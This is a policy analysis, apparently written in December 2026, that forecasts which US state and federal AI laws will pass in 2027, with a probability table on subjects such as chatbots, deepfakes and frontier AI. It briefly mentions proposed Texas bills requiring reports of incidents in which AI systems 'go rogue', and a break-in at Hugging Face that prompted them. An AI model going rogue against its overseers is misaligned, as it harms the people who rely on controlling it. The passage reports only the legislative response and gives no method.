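The election will probably affect which AI laws pass more than how many. Republican and Democratic states passed chatbot, insurance and data center laws at fairly similar rates in 2026, but only Democratic states have passed frontier AI laws or rules on AI layoffs. MultiState expects stronger AI safety laws in California, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Mexico and Oregon. Democrats already ran all five, so that expectation is based more on the summer's incidents than on the election. The new majorities will also have to handle abortion, school funding and taxes.

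Thirty-six states also elected governors. That makes past vetoes, one of the better predictors, less useful, because a veto by the last governor is weak evidence of what the next one will do. California is the most important case, because Newsom, who decided what its frontier law would contain, leaves office in January.

Texas offers the first look at bills for 2027. Legislators there filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day of filing (Ardary (2026), in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). By 20 November MultiState had found over 30 on AI, or at most one in forty. They cover safety oversight, labels on AI content, algorithmic pricing and moratoria on data centers, and some would require reports of incidents in which AI systems go rogue. Another bill would make data centers disclose how much water they use (Belger (2026), in *Texas bills target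 Flock cameras, THC workplace rules, school funding*).

The incident bills are the clearest sign so far that the break-in at Hugging Face has changed what legislators write. They are a weaker sign of what Texas will enact, because Democrats won the governorship and the House there but apparently not the Senate, so a law will need votes from both parties.

### What Congress might do

The main federal proposal has narrowed since the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Key members of both parties attacked it. In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from a broader package, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight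 bill introduced in House*, 2026).

The new bill would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. It would not affect states' general laws, their rules for deployers and users, or their protections for minors, so most chatbot and deepfake laws would probably survive.

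Eleven federal AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse with this Congress in early January unless it passes first. Democrats then take control of both the House and the Senate (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raises the problem of who decides what counts as stricter.

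Hashim expects a tougher bill, with narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Hashim argues that Democrats will need few Republican votes, companies will soften their opposition, and Trump might sign something that was unthinkable a year ago. Boris Shor, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told Newsweek that gridlock was most likely because the president keeps his veto. Shor's view seems safer, since Congress has argued over preemption for two years without passing any.

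Past policies are a poor guide to which state laws will become national. Connor and Clauset studied 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national, and tried to predict which ones would. Their models used 40 facts about each policy, such as its subject and the wealth of the states that adopted it first. The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "no". Some policies became national after a handful of states had adopted them and others after more than forty. Among policies that did become national, the number of adopting states was a reasonable guide to when. Knowing that twelve states have chatbot laws therefore helps little in predicting whether Congress will act on chatbots.

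### A forecast for 2027

The chances below are rough judgments, made on 5 December 2026, about what states will enact in 2027. The last column names the list that should show whether each outcome happened.

| Subject | Forecast for 2027 | Chance | Whose list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | More than the 159 of 2025 | 75% | NYU |
| Companion chatbots | At least six more states pass their first law | 80% | MultiState |
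| Sexual deepfakes | At least two more states ban nudification tools | 60% | MultiState |
| Election deepfakes | Fewer than five states pass their first law | 80% | Public Citizen |
| Algorithmic discrimination | No state passes a broad duty to prevent it | 90% | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Automated decisions | At least one more state requires notice and human review across several industries | 50% | IAPP |
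| Catastrophic risk | At least one more state makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents | 75% | MultiState |
| Prices | At least two more states restrict surveillance pricing | 70% | MultiState |
| Job losses | At least one more state makes employers report AI layoffs | 65% | MultiState |
| Data centers | A governor signs a statewide moratorium | 55% | NYU |

The total should rise partly because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota return to session. CCIA, which would prefer fewer state laws, also expects the activity to continue.

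Legislators in 37 states filed chatbot bills in 2026, and about 25 of those states still have no companion chatbot law. If three in ten of them pass one, the same share as in 2026, seven or eight more states will have one. A federal law on children and chatbots could prevent this, depending on its preemption clause.

Only two states still lack a law on sexual deepfakes. Legislators who want to do more will have to regulate the tools that make them, and MultiState thinks Republicans may follow Minnesota in doing so. The main uncertainty is whether Minnesota's ban survives in the appeals court, because sponsors elsewhere may wait for the ruling. Election deepfake laws face more settled legal problems, and 2027 has few major elections to prompt new ones.

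Bills against AI discrimination will probably keep failing, because the businesses that defeated the earlier ones still oppose them and can now cite Colorado's retreat from its own law as a precedent. The new Democratic trifectas make that outcome less certain. Bills that give people rights to notice and appeal have better prospects. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found twelve bills in eight states early in 2026 that would let people appeal automated decisions, and Colorado has since passed a version that its business groups could accept.

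One or two states a year have been passing frontier AI laws. The July break-in, the nearly unanimous vote in Illinois and a finished text that other states can copy all make another such law more likely. In September, Newsom also ordered California's agencies to speed up the state's plan for outside verifiers, which other states may also copy. The chance that any state forbids the release of a dangerous model is much lower, perhaps 10%, because governors in California and New York have both refused to sign a strict duty of that kind.

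Pricing and layoff bills have fairly easy targets, since several nearly passed in 2026 and voters care about grocery prices and jobs. The odds of a statewide data center moratorium are close to even. Voters approved more than 30 local measures against data centers in November, and MultiState counts nine winning candidates for governor who backed moratoria. But only two legislatures have ever passed a statewide moratorium, and Maine's governor vetoed the first.

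The chance that Congress displaces at least one state AI law in 2027 is perhaps 25%, and the chance that it stops the states from regulating AI generally is less than 5%.

If these chances are about right, seven of the ten forecasts in the table should come true. The chance that four or fewer come true would be about one in twenty if the forecasts were independent, but it is somewhat higher because a federal law or another serious incident could upset several at once. Most legislatures finish their sessions by July, so many of the forecasts can be checked then.

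Some results would cast doubt on the reasoning behind these predictions. If two or more states passed broad duties to prevent discrimination over business opposition, that would mean organized opponents matter less than the failures of 2024 to 2026 suggest. If the number of chatbot bills rose sharply again but fewer than three new states passed one, the popularity of child safety would look limited to a single year. A frontier law from a state with a Republican trifecta would show that the partisan pattern was not about the risk itself. And if the subjects with the most bills in March had the highest passage rates in July, bill counts would deserve more trust than past results justify.
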